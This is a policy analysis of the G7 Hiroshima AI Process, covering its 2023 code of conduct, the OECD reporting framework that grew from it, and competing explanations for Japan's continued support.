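# The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework and Japan's commitment on frontier AI risk

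## The Hiroshima AI Process and its code of conduct

The Hiroshima AI Process is the Group of Seven's (G7) work on governing advanced artificial intelligence. Japan launched it at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. Its best-known product is the Code of Conduct, which the G7 published on 30 October 2023. The code lists 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, ranging from testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon to respecting copyright. Japan has promoted the code ever since, partly through the Friends Group, a circle of supporting governments. Since February 2025, companies have also been able to publish their answers to an OECD-hosted questionnaire on how they apply the code.

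### What the G7 and the OECD can compel

The G7 is an informal group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Each year one country holds the presidency, hosts the summit and sets much of the agenda, and Japan did so in 2023. The G7 has no founding treaty and cannot make law. Its leaders' statements carry political weight but do not bind members or companies.

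The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a larger body of mostly wealthy countries whose permanent staff in Paris does much of the G7's analysis and drafting. Its members adopted AI Principles in 2019, and the G7 built the code on them. The principles are a recommendation, so each government decides how to apply them, and the OECD cannot require a company to test a model or publish a result.

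### Advanced AI, frontier AI and frontier risk

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The G7 did not define "most advanced" by size or ability, and the OECD later interpreted the code's scope very broadly. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the OECD accepts reports about any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition would seem to include ordinary spam filters.

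Frontier AI is a narrower category, covering only the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk means severe harm that such models could cause or enable, for instance by helping with a biological or cyber attack or by escaping human control. It does not include serious harms that much weaker systems already cause, such as biased hiring decisions, leaks of personal data and faked videos. The word "frontier" does not appear in the code, and a company can follow the code and report on it without having built a frontier model.

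### The launch in May 2023

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, put generative AI on the agenda of the G7 summit in Hiroshima a month ahead. "International rules need to be created," he told executives of regional newspapers on 19 April (*Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda*, BusinessWorld, 2023). OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier, and members of the European Parliament were calling for a world summit on the technology. In early May, Kishida met a group of AI experts, one of whom, Takahiro Anno, used a deepfake program to imitate Kishida's voice (Sim, 2023, *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*). On 15 May, Arab News Japan reported, Kishida told journalists that he wanted the summit to agree on drawing up international rules and to launch a "Hiroshima AI Process".

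Other governments were under pressure as well. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that artists were accusing AI companies of taking their work without permission, and that OpenAI's chief executive had told US lawmakers that week that regulating AI was essential. According to Asia Business Daily, the leaders agreed in their first session, on 19 May, to start the process. They confirmed it in their communiqué the next day.

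That communiqué, which "The World and Japan" Database (2023) reproduces, deals with AI mainly in a single paragraph that also covers virtual worlds and quantum technology. The leaders told their ministers to set up the process with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that runs practical AI projects, and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested discussing governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and other foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use. Their list did not include weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. The leaders also stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", which means making national rules compatible enough for a company to satisfy several at once, and accepted that approaches "may vary across G7 members".

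In his closing statement at the summit on 21 May, published as *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio* (2023), Kishida spoke at length about nuclear weapons, Ukraine, food and the climate but did not mention AI. The omission is not very significant given the war in Ukraine and the summit's setting in Hiroshima, but AI was still a side item there.

### From the summit to the code

On 7 September 2023 the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) issued ten draft principles for developers, together with an OECD report on members' concerns. The main ones were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The ministers left each jurisdiction free to apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments or a mixture of the two.

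The guiding principles and the code followed on 30 October, when the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed both and called on developers to commit to the code. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has the same 11 headings as the code but gives less detail under each and does not list severe risks. In the same statement the leaders told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

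The ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December. It has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects. The ministers also extended the principles from developers to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth, on trustworthy and responsible use. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, gives inconsistent dates for the framework on its *Hiroshima AI Process* page. The background section has the leaders agreeing it on 30 October, while the timeline correctly puts that in December. The code took a little over five months from the launch, and the full framework about seven. In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), the University of Tokyo professor Matsuo praised that pace: "Speed is of the essence here".

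### The 11 actions

Actions 1 and 2 concern finding and fixing problems. Before release, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to see how it fails. They should test at several checkpoints, in secure environments, and keep records that let them trace a fault to a dataset or a decision. After release, they should watch for incidents and misuse, and the G7 suggests bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses.

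Actions 3 to 5 are mostly about disclosure. A developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering the evaluations it ran, the limitations it found and the results of red-teaming. It should share information with other developers, governments and researchers, including reports of "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and of attempts to get around safeguards. It should also publish its risk management policies and train its staff to follow them.

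Action 6 covers security. The main asset to protect is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers should restrict access to the weights and guard against insiders as well as intruders. Action 7 covers watermarks and other marks of origin that let people recognise AI-generated content.

Under actions 8 and 9, developers should prioritize research on safety and social harm, and systems that help with the climate crisis, health and education. Under action 10, they should support international technical standards. Action 11 covers the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and intellectual property, including copyright.

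The code of conduct's provisions on testing models, securing model weights and disclosing dangerous capabilities directly address frontier risk, while those on watermarks, copyright and digital literacy have little to do with it.

### The risks in the first action

The G7 spelled out severe dangers in one place, a list of seven risks under action 1. Developers "commit to devote attention" to these risks, "as appropriate", when they design their tests. Much of the list comes from an earlier list of risks for red-teaming in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which the White House published voluntary commitments that several American AI companies had made to the US government in July 2023. The table compares the two lists.

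| Risk in the G7 code, October 2023 | Counterpart in the White House red-teaming list, July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Easier development or use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including by non-state actors | Yes, but without nuclear weapons or the mention of non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes |
| Harm to health or safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | Control of physical systems only |
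| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Copying only |
| Bias, discrimination and breaches of law, including privacy law | Bias and discrimination only |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation | None |
| One event setting off a chain reaction that harms a whole city, field of activity or community | None |

The first four rows cover what people usually mean by frontier risk. The table also lists the everyday harms of bias, privacy violations and disinformation, and the G7 did not rank any of these risks above another. The table does not mention loss of human control by name, but the closest entry is on models that copy themselves, which would matter because a system that can spread to other machines is hard to switch off. The chain-reaction entry is vague enough to cover both a regional power cut and something far worse.

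The code shares some phrasing with the American text. Both say of cyber capabilities, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Each of the eight White House commitments has a counterpart among the code's 11 actions. The actions with no White House counterpart cover written risk policies, technical standards, and the protection of data and intellectual property. The G7 leaders had raised both standards and intellectual property at Hiroshima. The White House had also announced in July that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Inflection AI, an American developer that had signed the July commitments, welcomed the G7 text in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as a way to make those commitments operate "not just in the US but globally".

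The severe risks were missing from the May communiqué and the September draft, and when they were added, the wording was largely American. This weakens the most obvious argument that Japan was concerned about frontier risk, which is that it steered through a code covering biological weapons and self-replication. The argument still has some force, because Japan chaired the talks and put its name to the result, and the G7 made the American list longer and somewhat graver, with nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure among the additions. The published statements don't record which government proposed these additions. Kishida himself seems to have emphasized other risks. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) introduced the "dark side of AI" with the example of disinformation. A single remark proves little, though it fits the topics the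 leaders had chosen a year before.

### What the code lacks

The code does not set capability thresholds, which some AI developers have since adopted. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will require extra safeguards or stop. The nearest thing to a limit in the code is a general sentence in the preamble, where the G7 wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not define "substantial", so developers can interpret it differently. For example, two developers might test whether their models can help a novice make a pathogen and get the same worrying result. If one delayed its release and the other judged the risk reasonable and went ahead, both could say in good faith that they had followed the code.

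The code also says that developers should test systems before release and keep transparency reports up to date, but the G7 set no deadlines for any of these actions and no intervals for repeating them.

The G7 also did not appoint a verifier. Action 1 includes independent external testing among its measures, but the developer chooses the tester, sets the scope of the test and decides how to respond to the result. The governments promised only to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable. That promise led to the OECD questionnaire.

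The code has no penalties for developers that ignore it, even if they have endorsed it. The worst they can face is bad publicity, if someone notices that they ignored the code.

The G7 called the code "voluntary guidance", for use while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, which is a fair defence of a stopgap that took five months. There is some evidence that the code influenced law. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, reported in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* that members of the European Parliament who worked on the EU's AI Act said the code had directly inspired some sections. These are politicians' own accounts of their influences, and the section that CSIS picks out concerns transparency obligations, so they don't show that the code's provisions on severe risks, in action 1, influenced any law. Although CAIDP belongs to the group of organisations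 that help promote the process, it has urged G7 leaders to turn the process's principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments cannot give the legal clarity that protecting human rights requires.

Supporting the code therefore demands little of a government. Japan does not have to pass a law or confront any company, and a minister can praise the code out of concern about disinformation, trade or engineered pathogens. But Japan was still promoting it when the Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026, well after Japan's G7 presidency ended and Kishida left office, and governments do not usually keep up that kind of effort for no reason. It remains to be asked how much this continued support reflects concern about frontier risk.

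## How the OECD turned the code into a reporting system

Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024 and inherited the promise to find a way of monitoring the code. The G7's industry, technology and digital ministers took this up when they met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. Most of their statement, the Trento Declaration, is about other subjects, such as undersea cables, semiconductors and quantum computing. On the Hiroshima AI Process, they undertook to develop "mechanisms to monitor the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that commit to it voluntarily. In an annex to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they gave two reasons: to "foster accountability" in the development of advanced AI, and to "understand the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct".

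The second aim is demanding because, to learn whether the code had any effect, the G7 would need to know what companies did before they adopted it and what they would have done without it. The ministers did not say how anyone would find that out, and the system the OECD later built collects companies' own descriptions of their practices.

G7 leaders backed the plan at their summit in Apulia in June. According to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a working group of G7 digital officials oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire. The OECD supported the work, and experts from business, academia, civil society and research institutes advised on it. When the OECD (2024) opened the draft for testing in July, it called the exercise a first step towards "a robust monitoring mechanism".

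### The pilot of summer 2024

The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024. (The Italian overview gives 9 July as the start date, but the OECD and the G7 ministers both give 19 July.) Twenty organisations from ten countries took part. Five of the countries were G7 members (the United States, Japan, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom), and the other five were Israel, Switzerland, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consulting firms that audit AI systems. No organisation from France or Italy took part, even though Italy held the G7 presidency.

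The draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the code action by action, with the text of each action above the questions about it. Under action 1, the OECD listed all seven risks, from biological weapons to chain reactions, then asked how the responding organisation identifies "the risks referenced in Action 1 of the Code of Conduct". A developer that did not test whether its AI could help with biological weapons would have had to admit it or leave an obvious gap in its answer. G7 members agreed to keep the pilot answers confidential so that participants could be candid, and outsiders therefore cannot see how anyone answered that question.

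Participants praised the draft's coverage and its close match with the code, and several thought it could become an international standard for reporting. They also had many complaints. The table sets the counts from the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) beside the version that companies eventually filled in.

| What participants asked for | Organisations, out of 20 | What they got in version 1 |
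|---|---|---|
| Fewer repetitive questions | 14 | 39 questions in place of at least 50, though several contain two or more questions |
| Flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links | 13 | Free text with links, which a third of the first 24 reports used heavily |
| Clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No limit on length |
| Explanations of key terms | 9 | No definitions on the form |
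| Closer alignment with other voluntary schemes | 6 | An assurance from the OECD that it had aligned the form with several risk management systems |
| Clarity about how the answers would be used | 6 | Publication in full, with a warning to leave out confidential information |

Some participants also wanted a choice of disclosure levels, such as publishing only aggregate results, but the OECD made full publication a condition of taking part. It also let companies save a half-finished form, whereas the pilot had required them to complete everything in one session.

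Unclear terms remained a problem. Nine organisations had asked what the OECD meant by "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". In version 1 the OECD still asked each company how it defines unreasonable risks. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 companies that had completed version 1. Many still found the intent of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give.

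The OECD's most important change for frontier risk was to drop the list of severe risks from the form, along with the question that referred to it. No participant is on record as requesting this. Version 1 does not mention biological or other weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or models that copy themselves. The OECD also stopped asking at which checkpoints a company tests its models. Companies can still raise these subjects under broader questions about misuse and "systemic risks", and the OECD kept the questions on protecting model weights. It may have cut the list only to shorten the form, since the draft reprinted the entire list three times and most participants had complained of repetition. But a government whose main concern was frontier risk would have had good reason to defend the dropped question, and nothing in the published account of the pilot shows that Japan or any other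 G7 member did so.

### The launch in February 2025

The OECD presented the pilot results to G7 members on 18 September 2024, and digital ministers discussed them in Cernobbio on 15 October. By then the Italian presidency planned to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, shorten it, build an online form and design a "brand" for participating organisations. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which handles much of the country's work on the process, dates the final text to 26 December in its *News & Updates*.

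The OECD launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, during the events around the AI Action Summit in Paris. It called the framework the first global system for companies to report on their efforts to make AI safe, and named 13 companies that had already pledged to complete it. Seven are Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Six are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

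The American companies on the list included three of the leading developers of frontier AI, which gave the launch much of its credibility. The Japanese companies were mostly in telecommunications, electronics and internet services. Their participation suggests that the process had strong support from Japanese business, though pledging to fill in a form was not a large commitment for any of the 13 companies.

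Companies had until 15 April, a little under ten weeks, to join the first round. After that, the OECD accepted reports at any time. In its launch announcement, the OECD said organisations were "welcome to update their reports annually", but its rules for participants require them to report at least every 12 months.

### What companies had to fill in

An organisation could report if its home jurisdiction belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adhered to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there could not take part. The OECD set no minimum size for the organisation or minimum capability for its models, so a small consultancy could report on the same terms as OpenAI. Business at OECD, which represents employers' and industry groups at the OECD, seems to have expected a narrower system. Its *Statement on the G7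 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) described the system as "aimed specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems".

The full questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections.

| Section of version 1 | Questions | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Definitions of risk, testing, use of outside experts |
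| Risk management and information security | 8 | Response to test results, privacy, copyright, protection of model weights |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | Published documentation, sources of training data |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | Staff training, records of incidents, sharing of information |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Watermarks, notices that a user is dealing with AI |
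| Research and investment in safety and social risks | 4 | Safety research, environmental risks |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | Digital literacy, the UN's development goals |

Almost all the questions invite free-text answers. The exception is a yes-or-no question on whether the company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge.

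The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process) estimates that all this takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. That is about five or six minutes a question, which is enough time to copy in existing policies but not to investigate whether staff follow them. The estimate was probably realistic for some companies, since a few of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had mostly rearranged material that was already public. Others had to collect new information, and several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved.

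### What the questions could draw out

One question in the section on risk evaluation begins, "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)", and also covers how the tests show whether a model is fit to leave development. A company can answer by explaining who does the testing, at what stage and by what method, which is useful to a customer choosing a supplier or a smaller developer setting up its own tests. But the company does not have to say which dangers its testers looked for or what they found. An answer such as "internal and external teams attack every major model before release" would be complete even if nobody had checked whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

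Elsewhere the OECD asks, "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" Version 1 has no direct question about capability thresholds, and this one comes closest. A developer that has committed to halt a release when a model reaches a certain level of ability could describe that policy in full here. Another could reply that its engineers review test results and make improvements, and the OECD would accept that too. Since the OECD does not ask what result would stop a release, a reader cannot tell whether the second developer has no such limit or just did not mention one.

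The OECD asks, "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?" A company can answer "yes" without saying how many incidents there were, how serious they were or how many it did not disclose. Bogen and colleagues found this to be a general weakness of questions that ask whether a company does something. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

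Merging questions made it easier for companies to leave things out. One item covers the metrics a company uses to evaluate risk, the limitations of those metrics, who can report vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who do. A company could write at length about its reward scheme and say little about the metrics.

There is still a reasonable case for open questions. Nobody in 2024 knew what good practice would look like across so many kinds of company, and checkboxes would have limited the answers to what the drafters had thought of. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said the vagueness had let them cover newer developments, including AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with some autonomy. The lack of questions about specific severe risks is harder to defend this way, because the drafters had already included those risks in the pilot. The replacement form of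 May 2026, version 2.0, did not fully solve the problem. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, a company could complete the new form without naming any of the risks it faces.

### What the OECD checks

When a report arrives, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. Under the rules, the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions."

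Even the OECD's test for completeness is light. Bogen and colleagues found several published reports in which companies had marked questions "not applicable", so the OECD evidently accepts that as an answer. That answer is often fair. For example, a firm that only advises clients has no model weights to protect.

Suppose a developer in Canada writes that independent experts test each of its models before release, and links to a policy containing the same claim. It then releases a model that no outsider has tested. The report still passes because the developer is in an eligible country, the box contains an answer and the link works.

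The OECD has some powers beyond these checks. It can ask for supporting information, which it will not publish, and for extra submissions between annual reports. It may also remove an organisation from its public list for being ineligible, for letting more than a year pass without a new report, or for failing to respond in time to a request for an extra submission. The final ground for removal, which would apply to the Canadian developer, is acting out of line with its reports or knowingly giving inaccurate information. But the rules do not make anyone responsible for looking for such cases, and they do not describe how an outsider could report one to the OECD. If a journalist or former employee did expose the developer, the heaviest penalty under the rules would be removal from the OECD's online list. The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* contained the same rules when the pilot of version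 2.0 was under way.

### The brand

The "HAIP Brand" is a list of organisations that have committed to the code and completed the questionnaire. The OECD displays each organisation's name and logo with its report, and can remove organisations from the list. The brand's own logo has a cherry blossom for Japan's presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots in the shape of a neural network, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

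On the same page, the OECD writes that the brand represents "a global commitment to transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". It is much more cautious in the disclaimer it attaches to the reports, where it states that being listed does not mean that it endorses an organisation's practices or AI systems, or certifies that the organisation complies with the code. The organisation alone is responsible for the accuracy of what it submits. The logo shows only that an organisation has said it supports the code and has answered the questions, but someone who sees it without the disclaimer could easily mistake it for a safety mark, like the label on a laboratory-tested electrical appliance.

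The brand lets Japan keep its national symbol attached to AI governance long after its G7 presidency, with little effort. It also creates some reputational risk, because a scandal at a listed company would reflect badly on the process Japan promotes. That risk could give the Japanese government reason to want either stricter checks or little scrutiny.

### Who shaped the form

The OECD credits governments, companies, academics and civil society with developing the questionnaire. Its paper *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 organisations that sat on a task force to advise on the questionnaire. Fourteen are companies or parts of companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. The others are a German AI research centre (DFKI), France's national testing laboratory (LNE) and SaferAI,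 a non-profit that works on AI risk management and the only one of the 17 that could be called a civil society group.

The companies therefore helped write the questions they would later answer. This was useful because developers know what records they keep and which questions would force them to reveal trade secrets. But they had little reason to ask for questions about failed tests or delayed releases. The OECD has not published the task force's discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company opposed such questions or argued for removing the list of severe risks.

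Industry had an openly stated interest in a single form. The OECD's *Building trust in AI*, a post that presents Anthropic's approach to transparency, criticises a "patchwork of overlapping expectations". It gives the example of the Hiroshima code and the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which require similar information in different amounts of detail. Business at OECD also welcomed the form as a step towards compatible rules across countries. These arguments don't depend on frontier risk and would apply equally well to a form about privacy or copyright.

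Task force members helped design the questionnaire but were not required to use it. Meta and Mistral AI were members but were not among the 13 companies that pledged to report, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 members had submitted a report by late 2025. The others also had the opportunity to influence the questions, so a lack of input does not explain why they had not reported.

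### What "monitoring" came to mean

Officials have used the word "monitoring" from the start, but not always with the same meaning. At Trento, ministers wanted to learn whether the code was effective. A year later, in MIC's *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), the Japanese ministry described a "monitoring mechanism" for "sharing the information on the status of application" of the code. That aim is much more modest, and it more accurately describes what the OECD built.

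In most fields, monitoring involves someone other than the party being monitored. A factory's emissions count as monitored when an inspector or a sealed instrument measures them, but usually not when the owner reports them in an annual letter. The OECD can observe for itself which organisations have reported, where they are based and how long ago they last did so, but it relies on what the companies tell it for everything else.

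A company's account of its own practices has some value once it is published under the company's name. Before February 2025, someone who wanted to compare how NTT and Google handle reports of misuse had to search through each company's policies, which might not cover the same topics. Now both companies answer the same 39 questions, so a researcher can see what one of them leaves out, and a former employee can point to a sentence that is untrue. The G7 has left that work to whoever chooses to do it, without giving them access to the companies' test results or internal records.

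## Three readings of Japan's support

Japan has promoted the Hiroshima AI Process under three prime ministers, even though nobody checks the companies' reports and its code of conduct has no penalties. There are at least three plausible reasons. Japan's leaders may be worried about frontier risk and see the process as one of their few tools against it. They may value the prestige it brings for little effort. Or they may want compatible rules across countries, so that Japanese companies can answer one set of questions instead of several and Japan can keep its own regulation light. Officials tend to cite risk, while legal scholars and companies tend to cite compatible rules. The prestige explanation comes mainly from scattered remarks by critics and observers.

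### Lasting concern

Kishida launched the Friends Group at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in May 2024. He said there that AI "affects humanity at large" and that there was an "urgent need" for international governance to make it safe. In *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put that need first in its summary of his remarks. In a keynote at the same meeting, which appeared in the Government of Japan's *co creation of the flow of change* (2024), he asked the group's members to address AI's "universal opportunities and risks" together.

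Later that month he linked the process to AI safety more directly, in a video message to the AI Seoul Summit, one of a series of international meetings on the subject. According to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2024), Kishida called the summit's work and the Hiroshima AI Process complementary. He also said that more international discussion of AI safety was essential for developers to put the code into practice.

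In the Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*, a speaker named Taira explicitly linked the Hiroshima AI Process to severe risks. He listed four dangers too large for any one country: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve on their own, and loss of human control. He wanted international governance modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, and he presented the process as part of Japan's contribution. He also insisted that such governance include China, one of the main countries building powerful models. Yet developers based in China cannot report under the framework.

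Japanese ministers were using similar language by late 2026. On 20 October, at an online meeting of G7 digital ministers, communications minister Hisayuki Fujii said it was very important for the G7 to discuss frontier AI in more depth, and that the Hiroshima AI Process should respond nimbly to new risks. The French chair's statement from the meeting covered loss of control and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It also named the Reporting Framework among the existing work that G7 members could use, according to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told another French-hosted meeting that the most advanced AI was creating new security problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to deal with them together (Jiji Press, 2026, *Takaichi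 Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*).

The case also rests on Japan's persistence. In CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (June 2025), Tagui Ichikawa describes how governments turned from AI safety towards innovation and national interest at the start of 2025, when the second Trump administration took office and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The Reporting Framework opened during the events around that summit, and Japan kept recruiting supporters for it afterwards. According to *Unmitigated?*, the framework also produced the first structured reports on how companies manage AI risk. Someone who believes in Japan's concern can therefore argue that Japan helped create a place for companies to report on AI risk, and kept supporting it when it could have let the framework lapse without much criticism.

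This is a reasonable argument, but it assumes that Japan already had its 2026 concerns in 2023. In his 2024 speech, Kishida concentrated on disinformation and promised support for technology that verifies who created a piece of content. Takaichi named loss of control two and a half years later, when models were far more capable. Italy and France also helped Japan keep the process going. Italy oversaw the drafting of the questionnaire, and France put the framework into the G7's discussions of frontier AI.

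Hiroki Habuka, a legal scholar at Kyoto University, calls Japan's policy of maximum support for the use of AI "consistent and stable" in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, published in October 2025.

### Inexpensive diplomacy

Nobody appears to have published the sceptical case in full. A reader can piece it together from separate criticisms and observations, but the people who made them do not accuse Japan of insincerity, and some admire its approach.

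The argument starts from the fact that the process imposes no obligations. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) supports the process and wants the G7 to develop it, but acknowledges that such voluntary codes have "no guarantees or enforceability measures". The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) praises Japan's voluntary approach for encouraging innovation, but adds that stronger transparency and enforcement would help make accountability last.

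The process also requires little of Japan, since the OECD runs the website and the companies write the reports, but Japan gets credit for it. MIC's *Reporting Framework* page describes the system as "a direct outcome" of a process that began under Japan's G7 presidency. Before the Friends Group's March 2026 meeting, MIC described it as a discussion that Japan would lead (*広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告*, 2026). In a report on an event that MIC, the Cabinet Office and Japan's AI safety institute had supported, the University of Tokyo (2026) wrote that it was "no exaggeration to say that Japan is taking the lead" in disclosure on AI governance. Its reason was that Japan had more participating companies than any other country. A country could have the most participating companies even if their reports contained nothing about frontier risk.

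春夏冬's report on the October meeting gives a more specific account of what Japan gains. If the G7 built a new international body for frontier AI, governments would have to compete over its design and leadership from the beginning, whereas using what already exists lets Japan bring along a framework it started. The report also warns that adding countries to the Friends Group does not by itself produce more company reports.

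Japan's support also has diplomatic benefits beyond prestige. Ichikawa expects Japan to keep courting developing countries through the Friends Group while China tries to increase its own influence among them. That would be a serious foreign policy aim, but Japan could pursue it without caring whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen.

Ichikawa also gives the clearest published example of reputation driving Japanese AI policy. In February 2024 a project team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have made developers of advanced AI notify the government and report to it. According to Ichikawa, the party wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused problems somewhere in the world, and was not necessarily trying to reduce risks in Japan. This is one scholar's interpretation, and Ichikawa ultimately treats the episode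 as part of Japan's interest in compatible rules. The bill would also have placed real duties on developers, whatever the party's reasons.

A sceptic could also point to the French meeting in November 2026, where Takaichi called for more cooperation on safety but did not sign the closing document (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). That looks like a willingness to make speeches and avoid commitments. It would also fit a government that worried about the risks but disliked the particular text, or one that wanted to protect its light approach to regulation.

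The sceptical case is weakest in explaining why Japan continued to support the process. Governments usually get most of their publicity from launching an initiative, and a questionnaire in its second year gets little attention. A government that only wanted attention could have moved on to something new after 2023. The sceptic's best reply is that the Hiroshima AI Process is already named after a Japanese city, while a new initiative might fail or be led by someone else.

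### Compatible rules

Suppose a company in Osaka sells an AI system in Japan, Germany and Canada, and each government asks how the company tests it. If the governments define risk differently and use different forms, the company has to do much of the work three times. If all three base their questions on the Hiroshima code, one set of records might be enough.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa make this case in detail. Most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, they note, so compatible rules among those countries would avoid "duplicate compliance costs" and make innovation easier. They argue that a voluntary code can bring rules closer together in two ways. It can serve as common guidance, which companies follow to prepare for later regulation or refer to in contracts, and which courts may consider when deciding who is liable for harm. Governments can also build the code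 into national law by citing it, using the same content or formally adopting it. The two scholars also want the G7 to add ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress, so they are not simply arguing for less regulation.

The goal of keeping Japanese law light is clearer in Habuka's later paper for CSIS. Japan's government wants the country to be the "world's most AI-friendly country", and in 2025 parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which asks companies to cooperate with government policy but does not penalise those that refuse. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk AI system can break the law just by failing to follow a required process, such as keeping technical documentation. In Japan such processes are guidance, and whether the authorities act depends on whether harm has occurred. Habuka considers neither approach inherently better. He wants international rules that let the two coexist,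 with Japan as a trusted link between them.

The AI Promotion Act gives the government authority to investigate risks from AI, and Habuka suggests that the government could use the Reporting Framework when it studies advanced models. Japan could then learn what developers do without creating a separate legal duty to report. This would suit companies, but the government would rely on answers that the OECD does not verify.

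Ichikawa explains the same policy as a strategic choice. Japan cannot set standards through the size of its AI industry as the United States can, or lead global standardisation as the EU can. But it can help the others agree on core principles, partly because it is relatively neutral and the only Asian member of the G7. Ichikawa concludes that Japan's strategy is "more concerned with ensuring interoperability than with reducing domestic risks" from AI.

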